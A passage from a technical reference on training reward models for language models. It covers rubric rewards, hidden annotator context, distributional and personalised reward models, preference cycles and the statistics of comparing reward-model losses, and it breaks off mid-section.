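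The 8.1-point gain over the Bradley-Terry model on Arena Hard v2 is the largest in the table, but the reward model that used written principles was also a generative version that reasons before it answers and takes about 100 times as much computation as a scalar model. The result supports the combination of principles and reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the principles contributed. The policy never saw the principles, so it had to learn what usually satisfies them.

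Rubrics seem to suit explicit requirements best. Liu and colleagues' rubrics helped most clearly on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. On general requests, their policy beat the Skywork policy on Arena-Hard only after correction for style, and the two were level on AlpacaEval after correction for length.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with one written principle and 2,000 safety prompts, without any preference data for the new task. The principle was to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, and make refusals gentle and constructive. Their policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than one trained with Skywork's reward model, and it offered more alternatives when it refused. GPT-4.1 also preferred its writing, though GPT-4.1 had helped label their reward model's training data.

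Medical tasks provide further evidence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over policies trained on a language model's direct ratings. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use rubrics. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), models wrote rubrics from reference answers they had produced themselves. Training on these rubrics produced better policies than training on direct judgements for all three models tested, and for two of them the results were similar to those with physicians' rubrics. Neither comparison included a Bradley-Terry reward model.

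By 2026, developers were also combining rubrics with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one experiment that used verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

### Criteria that fit the label

Many rubric datasets start from pairs whose winner is already known. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the prompt, both answers and the label, and asked for criteria that explain the preference. The same model then judged the pair under those criteria, and they kept only the rubrics that led it to the labelled winner. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar procedure. At scoring time, Liu and colleagues' rubric writer is given only the prompt, so the label doesn't leak into the test. It could still leak into the training data, because those rubrics were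 written with the label available.

In one HH-RLHF pair, the chosen answer only remarks that studying for a test is a tough one, while the rejected answer gives a paragraph of advice. The label is probably a mistake, but a rubric writer that knows it could still justify it with a criterion such as "acknowledges the user's difficulty without lecturing". A judge following that rubric would agree with the label, so the filter would keep the pair. The rubric writer would then learn to write the wrong criteria for similar prompts.

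Swapping the labels on a sample of pairs and running the procedure again can help detect this. If the language model writes equally plausible rubrics for the swapped labels, and these pass the filter just as often, passing the filter is not evidence that a label is right. Another safeguard is to withhold the labels when generating rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) generates its rubrics from the query alone and uses the benchmark answers and labels only to test them.

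To check whether wrongly inferred criteria are causing errors, the developer can score the same pairs with no context, with the inferred context and with a context that people have confirmed. If accuracy is high with the confirmed context but low with the inferred one, the problem is in how the criteria are written, not in the reward model. If accuracy is low even with the confirmed context, the problem is probably in the reward model. Since CARMO's criteria can change from run to run, the developer can also generate them several times and check how often the preferred response changes.

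### Swapping the context

A reward model can ignore its context and still get high ordinary pairwise accuracy, as PrincipleBench shows. A better test uses two good answers, A and B, and two contexts. People should confirm that A is better in the first context and B in the second, and neither context should quote an answer or name the winner. The model scores both answers under each context and passes only if it scores A higher in the first and B higher in the second.

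A model that ignores the context gets exactly one of the two rankings right, so its average accuracy is 50% but its pass rate is 0%. Random guessing passes 25% of the time. The pass rate of a model with average accuracy a lies between 2a − 1 and a. A model with an accuracy of 0.867 could therefore pass as few as 73% of the tests.

Splitting the gaps into two parts shows why a model fails. The general preference is (g₁ + g₂) / 2, and the effect of the context is (g₁ − g₂) / 2. The model passes when the effect of the context is larger than the absolute value of the general preference.

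| g₁ | g₂ | General preference | Effect of the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Passes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Fails, because a general preference for A outweighs the context |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Fails, because the model ignores the context |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Fails, because the context has the opposite effect |

With 200 such tests, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The developer should also reword each context without changing its meaning, which should not change the ranking, and add an irrelevant sentence, which should barely change the gap. If the ranking changes in these controls, the model is reacting to the wording. In some tests, the context should conflict with the model's general preferences, for instance by asking for a plain answer when the other one is longer and better formatted, because Pitis and colleagues' models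 failed most often in such cases.

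## When the context is not recorded

A developer can add context to a reward model's input only if someone recorded it or can reconstruct it. Otherwise, votes from beginners and experts, or from people judging helpfulness and people judging harmlessness, are mixed together without labels, and a plain pairwise reward model has to combine their conflicting preferences.

### What pooled votes teach the model

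Suppose 60% of annotators get 1 more unit of utility from answer A than from answer B, while 40% get 5 more units from B. Everyone chooses without error. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the plain loss settles at a reward gap of

log( 0.6 / 0.4 ) = 0.41

in favour of A. The average difference in utility is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better on average. The votes don't show that the minority cares five times as much. If the minority preferred B by only 0.1 units, the votes would still split 60 to 40, but A would be better on average, by 0.56. No training method can distinguish these two cases from the choices alone.

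Errors in the choices would help a little, because people who care little make more errors and their votes partly cancel out. If each annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would pick it 0.7% of the time. A would then win 44% of all votes, for a gap of −0.24.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general result about pooled votes. It uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the alternatives:

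BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here n is the number of answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, a score for each answer that can vary independently of the others, and a small penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers exactly as the Borda count does.

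With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. A third answer can change that. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

B now scores about 0.31 higher than A, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. The developer's choice of which answers to show people therefore affects which group prevails. Most answers in real datasets appear in only one pair, so these datasets don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the Borda count approximates what a neural reward model learns.

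Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

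Pooling is much less harmful when hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others do.

### Predicting a spread of scores

The same researchers propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and computes the chance of a win as

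P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2, the better answer wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but 68% of the time when both are 3. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score values. Both train on ordinary preference pairs, with no information about the annotators.

The spread represents disagreement between hidden contexts, so it should remain even with unlimited data. But votes on one pair aren't enough to determine it, because a difference of 2 between mean scores with standard deviations of 1 predicts the same votes as a difference of 6 with standard deviations of 3. The model has to infer the spread from many comparisons involving similar answers.

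To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variation in utility that the visible text explains:

r² = Var(μ) / ( Var(μ) + average of s² )

On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-deviation version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the two combined. The fixed-value version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but a developer can compare r² across datasets only within one version, because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in the first and for the harmlessness pairs alone in the second.

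The team also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair contained a safe answer and a jailbroken one.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Prefers jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Plain | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Plain | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
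| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this is μ − 2.33s. A jailbroken answer with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores −1.65, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.16, so the refusal ranks higher.

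Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions preferred jailbroken answers more often than the plain model did until the team applied the cautious rule. With that rule, helpfulness accuracy was about 2 points lower than the plain model's. The results come from scoring existing answers, so they don't show how a trained policy would behave. These models also can't adapt to a new user, because they estimate how much people disagree but not who holds which view.

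### Low-rank models of users

A developer may know who voted without knowing why. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use recorded features of each annotator, such as age and education, in a bilinear reward:

r(u, x, y) = uᵀ Θ φ(x, y)

The vector u holds the user's features, φ(x, y) represents the prompt and answer as numbers, and the matrix Θ determines how each user feature changes the value of each answer feature. With 20 user features and 4,096 answer features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Lee, Sun and Liu restrict it to a low rank k, so k shared traits explain all the differences between users. At rank 3, two smaller matrices with 12,348 entries in total can represent Θ.

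In the blue sky example from the start of this reference, one trait could be technical detail. Suppose the child's taste for it is −1 and the physics student's is 2, and the level of technical detail is 0.5 in the everyday answer and 1.5 in the scattering answer. Multiplying taste by level gives the everyday and scattering answers scores of −0.5 and −1.5 for the child, and 1 and 3 for the student, so the everyday answer correctly ranks first for the child and the scattering answer for the student.

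The method needs user features but no earlier choices from a new user. Lee and colleagues tested it on simulated users and on PersonalLLM, a dataset in which eight language models answer each prompt and ten reward models score the answers. The policy picked one of the existing answers, so the tests didn't involve training a language model. It lost less reward than policies that estimated the full matrix, including one that was equally cautious about uncertain estimates. However, the researchers had generated the true preferences from a low-rank matrix, and in the simulations the advantage shrank as its rank rose from 1 to 5. The tests show that the method works when preferences have this low-rank structure, but not that real users' preferences have it.

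If no user features exist, the model can learn each user's traits from their choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, LoRe:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is a representation of the prompt and answer, the columns of V are reward directions that all users share, and w_u holds one user's weight on each direction. For a new user, V stays fixed and training fits only the few numbers in w_u. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead trains an encoder that estimates the weights from a few choices in a single pass, without fitting them for each new user.

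The data must link each vote to a user, and the number of votes per user varies widely between datasets. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports tests on PRISM, which has 1,287 users with about six dialogues each, and on a set of Reddit summaries with 40 users and about 3,750 pairs each. The Reddit test leaves half the users out of the main training and uses 50 pairs from each of them for adaptation.

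Adapting to an unseen user can also make predictions worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports a test with five simulated users and 50 examples for each. A sparse mixture of reward experts improved after adaptation, but two other mixture models got worse. The test also left little room for personalisation to help, because a single shared reward model already averaged 92.4% accuracy on these users. Each example paired a user's highest-ranked answer with their lowest-ranked one, and most people probably agree on such pairs. None of these tests shows that predicting a user's choices more accurately would lead a policy to write better answers for that user.

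### Latent user variables that the model ignores

Pitis and colleagues turned a user's choices into a written profile, while *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses a latent variable model to turn them into a vector. An encoder reads some of the user's choices and predicts a distribution over this vector, which then becomes an input to the reward model. The method needs several choices from each user but no description of the user. It also trains policies that take the vector as input, so that they can adapt to a user at test time. The experiments cover three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks.

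Differences in reward scale between users caused a problem in policy training. If one user's reward gaps are far larger than another's, a policy trained on both will mostly follow the first user. The method therefore adds a pairwise classifier that keeps every user's rewards within similar bounds.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found a more basic failure. When each user has few choices and the reward model is very flexible, the model can learn to ignore the user vector and become a single reward model for everyone. To counter this, they add an imaginary annotator for each real one, who makes the opposite choice on every pair, and use that symmetry to guide the encoder. They report less of this failure and better predictions of preferences.

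A developer can detect the failure with a version of the context swap. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that keeps the questions fixed and replaces a user's vector with another user's or with the population average. The test also includes a model trained without user vectors. If accuracy stays the same after the swap, any gain over the original model came from extra training on typical preferences, not from personalisation.

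### Adapting from example choices

In-context adaptation uses no separate encoder. The model reads a few of a person's choices as examples, then a new pair, and predicts which option that person will choose, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) found that choices alone may not be enough when the new person differs from those in the training data.

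The analysis assumes that a person's reward gap is Δ = dᵀθ, a sum of feature differences d weighted by the person's weights θ. A simplified transformer averages the examples, counting each choice as +1 or −1, and applies a fixed linear map to estimate θ. But the average choice is tanh(Δ/2), which flattens out as preferences get stronger. For gaps of 1, 2 and 4, it is 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A linear map that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 will turn 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4. With several features, some weights shrink more than others, which can reverse a ranking.

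Sun, Xu and Wei call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only this simplified model. Under their assumptions, logistic regression would recover θ from enough of one person's choices, because the frequency of each choice gives the log odds. The result is therefore better evidence against a linear shortcut than against learning from choices.

Their solution adds response time. In the standard psychological model that they use, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold. People therefore decide faster when they care more. The average choice z and the average response time t then give the gap directly:

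Δ = ½ · E[z] / E[t]

A gap of 1 gives an average time of 0.23 units, and a gap of 4 gives 0.12. The formula requires averages over several people with the same preferences who answer the same question, so the developer must already know which people share preferences.

The researchers tested the simplified model and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simulated people:

| Model | Information | Familiar kinds of people | Unfamiliar kinds |
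|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Choices | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simplified | Choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | Choices | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 | Choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy on people outside the training group but lowered it on people within the group. In real data from 42 participants who chose between pairs of foods, GPT-2's accuracy on people outside the training group rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. The model's inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods, which a chatbot developer would not have. Reading time would also complicate using the method on text, since a long answer can slow down even someone with a strong preference. The experiments did not include training a policy.

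### Preferences that go in circles

Pooling different groups' preferences can produce combined preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model trained with the plain pairwise loss gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a tie for every pair.

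Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, the log odds that answer i, with vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), beats answer j are

s(i, j) = aᵢ · bⱼ − bᵢ · aⱼ

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. If every vector is (r, 1), the formula reduces to rᵢ − rⱼ, the plain Bradley-Terry model. If the vectors have equal length and point at 0°, 120° and 240°, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A squared length of 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities in the example. The full model adds up several such two-dimensional terms, weighted according to the prompt.

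Zhang and colleagues' general preference model trains on ordinary pairs and needs no user information, but it can't tell users apart. On four small sets of circular preferences, it ranked 100% of pairs correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model ranked 50.0% to 62.9% correctly. A single ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the limit. Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and tested on different pairs from the same dataset, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles but is weak evidence of how well it handles new prompts. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback ratings by changing the criterion between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness. If the developer had recorded the criterion for each pair, a scalar model that takes it as context could represent these preferences too.

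On RewardBench, the best version scored 82.3 to Bradley-Terry's 74.9 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 91.9 to 90.6 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The benchmark compares only two answers per prompt, so preference cycles can't explain these gains. The extra dimensions may simply have made the model easier to train.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies, starting from Llama 3 8B. The reward for an answer was its average log odds of beating other answers from the current policy, which resembles a Borda count over those answers. The results are weak evidence for better policies, because raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher than with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but win rates corrected for length were lower in 10 of the 12. In one final round, the raw rate rose from 44.2% to 48.3% while the corrected rate fell from 42.2% to 37.7%, and the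 average answer grew from 2,151 to 2,582 tokens.

### Whose preference the policy should follow

Once a developer has identified the groups, the simplest option is to give each user the answer that suits them. Lee and colleagues distinguish this goal from training one shared policy that has no information about who is asking. A shared policy has to compromise, and so does any policy whose answers affect people other than the user. It makes sense to give more detail to users who prefer it, but a user's wish for dangerous instructions is not a good reason to provide them.

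The usual compromise is to maximise the average reward over the people who will use the system. In the example where 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, that means choosing B. A becomes the better choice only if more than five-sixths of users prefer it. Lee and colleagues stress that these shares should come from the people the system will serve, not from the annotators. Otherwise, a model trained mostly on college students' votes would serve preschool children badly.

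Averaging accounts for how much is at stake. It would keep the Pell Grant in the admissions chatbot's answers, because a small annoyance for many users weighs less than a large loss for a few. But averaging requires a common unit for how much people care, and their choices don't provide one. Suppose two people care equally, but one picks the response they prefer 95% of the time and the other 65%. Their fitted reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.62, so the more consistent person counts almost five times as much. Rescaling everyone to the same range removes this effect, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care.

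A high average can also hide a very bad result for a minority. If 95% of users rate A at 10 and B at 9, while 5% rate A at 0 and B at 10, A wins on average by 9.5 to 9.05. B wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group. Averaging the logarithms of the rewards, which Lee and colleagues mention as an alternative, also favours the minority more than a plain average does. Both rules depend on the level of each group's scores, which pairwise training leaves undetermined, and both can give a small group a lot of power. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

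People who know the rule can also exploit it. In the three-answer example, B wins the Borda count although 60% prefer A. If that majority falsely ranks C above B, B's count falls from 0.63 to 0.43 and A wins with 0.57. The incentive to misreport remains if people are asked how strongly they feel and their replies are averaged, since anyone can claim a preference of 5 when their true preference is 0.1.

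## Comparing reward models before training a policy

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare the reward models first, on preference pairs that none of them was trained on. A new loss often changes accuracy by a percentage point or so, while a different base model or dataset can change it by ten. If the base model or dataset varies along with the loss, the developer learns little about the effect of the loss.

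### Holding everything else fixed

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same small dataset and tested them on RewardBench. When trained on ratings, the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.2 and the one from Gemma 2 9B scored 88.1. Among versions of the same Llama model, the raw pretrained one scored 72.9, one with supervised fine-tuning from the Tulu 3 project scored 84.2, and the one from that project's final training stage scored 80.2.

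Training data can matter just as much. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma 2 27B with the plain loss on each of three collections of preference pairs. The model scored 88.1 with about 700,000 pairs from an earlier public mixture, 92.6 with a new mixture of 378,000 pairs, and 93.8 with about 80,000 pairs selected from the new mixture.

A fair test of a new loss therefore needs several controls:

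1. Train the plain model and the variant on the same pairs, from the same version of the same base model. If the variant also uses ratings or context, add a control that uses the same information in a simpler way.
2. Tune the learning rate separately for each loss, with the same number of trials. A rate that suits the plain loss may be too high for a loss that concentrates on a few pairs. The number of epochs needs tuning too, because Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to common practice.
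3. Choose the checkpoint on validation pairs, and keep the final test out of every such choice.
4. Repeat each run with at least five random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer.
5. Test on held-out pairs from the training source and on sets from other sources, after removing prompts that also occur in the training data.

### How large a difference has to be

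Pairwise accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error on a test set of n independent pairs is

SE = √( a · (1 − a) / n )

where a is the accuracy. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way.

| Test pairs | Accuracy | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 70% | 0.5 |
| 2,985 (the size of RewardBench) | 93% | 0.5 |

Two models tested on the same pairs allow a more precise comparison, because the pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Let b be the share of pairs that only the new model ranks correctly and c the share that only the old one does. The new model's lead is d = b − c, with a standard error of

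SE(d) = √( (b + c − d²) / n )

With 1,000 pairs, b = 8% and c = 6%, the lead is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points. The lead is not quite conclusive even with the smaller standard error.

Many of the gains in earlier sections are small. On test pairs from the training source, margins based on GPT-4's grades raised accuracy by 0.9 points, hidden-state regularisation by 1.1 points with the larger training set, and the goal-conditioned contrastive loss by 2.3 points. If two models disagree on 14% of pairs, a developer needs about 11,000 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

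The formula accounts only for the choice of test pairs, but accuracy also varies between training seeds. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.8 points and the developer trains five models with each loss. Seed variation alone then gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 0.8 · √(2/5) = 0.5 points. Combined with the 1.2 from the test pairs, the total is about 1.3. The developer would need more seeds to reduce the 0.5 and more test pairs to reduce the 1.2.

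Trying many variants also inflates the best score. If eight losses are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.5 points, the highest will be about 0.7 points above the average by luck. The same happens when a team evaluates many checkpoints on a benchmark and reports the best.

### Eight losses on Skywork's data

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published one of the broadest comparisons of losses, using Gemma 2 27B and their 80,000 selected pairs. They hoped that losses designed to widen the reward gap would beat the plain one. With p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap, the alternatives were:

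- **Focal:** the loss from the section on weighting, which emphasises hard pairs.
- **Focal with penalty:** a similar weight that stays at 1 for every wrongly ranked pair and shrinks only when p rises above one half.
- **Hinge:** max(0, m − Δ), which stops pushing once the gap reaches m.
- **Margin squared error:** (Δ − m)², which also pulls gaps larger than m back down.
- **Cross-entropy:** −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻), which pushes each chosen answer's score up and each rejected answer's score down, without comparing them.
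- **Tempered log:** (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t) with a negative t, which puts almost no force on pairs that the model ranks confidently the wrong way round.
- **Temperature:** −log σ(Δ/T), the plain loss with the gap divided by a constant.

These are the RewardBench scores:

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
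| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The plain loss came first overall only because of the chat category. It came fourth on the average of the other three categories, behind the temperature loss and both focal losses.

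The temperature loss gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise. Dividing the score gap by T affects the course of training but not which rankings fit the data best, because the model can compensate by multiplying all its scores by T. Yet the temperature run scored 1.5 points lower on chat and 0.7 higher on safety than the plain run. The plain and focal losses differ by about as much, so their differences are weak evidence for either. Liu and colleagues also list only one learning rate for the 27-billion-parameter model and one score per loss, so another rate might change the order.

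Larger differences are more informative. The tempered log's 4-point drop on hard chat fits its design, since the pairs that are hardest for the model have little effect on its training. Cross-entropy did far worse than the rest on chat but best on safety, possibly because a refusal can often be judged on its own, while a chat answer is judged mainly against another answer.

The selected data may also have left little for a new loss to improve. About 73% of the pairs came from Magpie, a synthetic collection in which a reward model scored five answers per prompt and the highest and lowest formed the pair. Such data probably contains few near ties, and it has no labelling errors by human annotators. Liu and colleagues then kept the pairs with the highest average scores, the top 30% in maths and in code and the top 10% elsewhere. From a safety dataset, they kept only the adversarial pairs that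 an earlier version of their model already ranked correctly, because the full set had damaged the model's general performance. This step removes many wrong labels, but also many hard, correctly labelled pairs. That leaves few hard pairs for focal weighting to emphasise and few wrong labels for a noise-resistant loss to handle. The experiment supports using the plain loss on carefully filtered data, but it is much weaker evidence for a noisy set such as HH-RLHF.

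The results are also in doubt because about 5,000 of the training prompts may have matched prompts in RewardBench. Removing those pairs and retraining raised the score from 93.8 to 94.3, although the new run also used a validation set to decide when to stop. That 0.5-point change is larger than the spread in scores among the top four loss functions.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question the Bradley-Terry loss on different grounds. They argue in their November 2024 paper that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it gives the truly better of two answers the higher score. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. The Bradley-Terry loss goes further by also training the model to predict the probability of each choice accurately.

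This argument works for picking the best of several finished answers, but not fully for training a policy with a KL penalty, because the gaps between scores also matter there, as with inflated margins. Suppose three answers are equally likely at the start and score 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the best policy writes the top answer 67% of the time. If another reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the best policy writes the top answer more than 99.9% of the time.

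If only the order of answers matters, a reward model can be trained as an ordinary classifier instead of with the pairwise loss. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two examples, a winner and a loser, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its log odds serve as the reward. A classifier that labels both answers in a pair correctly also orders them correctly, so the share of pairs it misorders can't exceed the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. If it mislabels 5% of each, it misorders at most 10% of pairs. The method also works with off-the-shelf tools such as boosted decision trees.

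Their experiments combined six language models, two datasets (the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF), three ways of sampling answers, six noise levels, four amounts of data, three kinds of reward model and five seeds, for more than 12,000 runs. To limit the computation, they trained small models on fixed numerical representations of the text. An existing reward model served as the annotator and picked the truly better answer with probability σ(β · true gap). Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. Each new reward model then selected the best of 500 answers, and the annotator model scored the selected answer.

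The classifiers did better overall. Their performance dropped less as labels got noisier, and with β = 1 they beat the Bradley-Terry model at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Its worse results elsewhere are surprising, because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

The classifier has the same objective as the cross-entropy loss that came last in the Skywork comparison, but differences between the experiments may explain part of the conflict in their results. Skywork's filtered data probably had few wrong labels, and the classifier also lost in the simulations when few labels were wrong. The experiments also trained different models, with Skywork updating a whole 27-billion-parameter network, and measured different things. A developer with noisy labels and a small model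 on fixed representations has reason to try the classifier. For fine-tuning a large model on clean pairs, the evidence favours the plain loss.

Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the annotator's choice is close to random. In a worked example with normally distributed quality, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when β times the spread of quality equals 1, and 77.8% when it equals 2. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should label them more accurately.

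In the experiments, cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were the middle two of ten, and smaller when they were the best and worst. Pairs drawn at random were more like the middle pairs than the best-and-worst pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

However, people may be unable to say whether a decent recipe is better than a good explanation of a tax form, although a simulated annotator can always compare the two scores. That comparison may not be meaningful either if the annotator models were trained only on same-prompt pairs, which don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. Cross-prompt pairs could therefore train a new model to predict which prompts tend to score highly, which doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt. Tests with human annotators would show how much this matters.

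### Regression on ratings

Ahrabian and colleagues compared regression on annotators' ratings with the plain pairwise loss for all 40 of their base models, which had 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They used the version of HelpSteer2 with ratings for five qualities for regression and the version with preferences for the pairwise loss. They tried ten learning rates for each model and method.

Regression won on 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. The exceptions were Phi-3-small, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Falcon3 1B. In the earlier test with a 70-billion-parameter model, regression led the plain loss by only 1.5 points.

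Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap closes as base models get stronger, but their own results don't show this clearly:

| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 2.8 |

The strongest model in the table has a larger gap than average, and the weakest has the smallest.

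The pairwise Bradley-Terry models may also have done worse because they were trained less. They trained for one epoch on about 7,000 pairs in batches of 64, or roughly 110 updates, while the regression models trained for two epochs on about 20,000 rated answers, or roughly 600 updates. Many of the Bradley-Terry scores are so close to the 50% expected from random guessing that the models may have learned too little. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5 instead of 68.7 when trained with the same plain loss on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues also report that Bradley-Terry training was less stable and more prone to overfitting.

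The regression models had another advantage in that they also learned from preferences. To combine their five predicted ratings into one score, the team searched for the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. The results are good evidence for using ratings when the dataset is small, but they don't show that squared error is a better objective than the Bradley-Terry loss when each has enough data.

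### Joint training on pairs and ratings

In July 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, proposed training on both kinds of label at once. Their model, SMORM, has one language model and two scoring layers. One layer produces the usual score for the pairwise loss, and the other predicts the ratings. The total loss is

L = −log σ(Δ) + Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ − actual ratingₖ)²

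where k runs over qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The first term averages over preference pairs and the second over rated answers, and the two datasets need not share any prompts. Both losses shape the same internal states, so ratings can help the pairwise score and preferences can help the ratings. Zhang and colleagues prove that joint training lowers the error of both layers in the limit of large data, under assumptions that include a positive correlation between the two kinds of label.

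These are RewardBench scores for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

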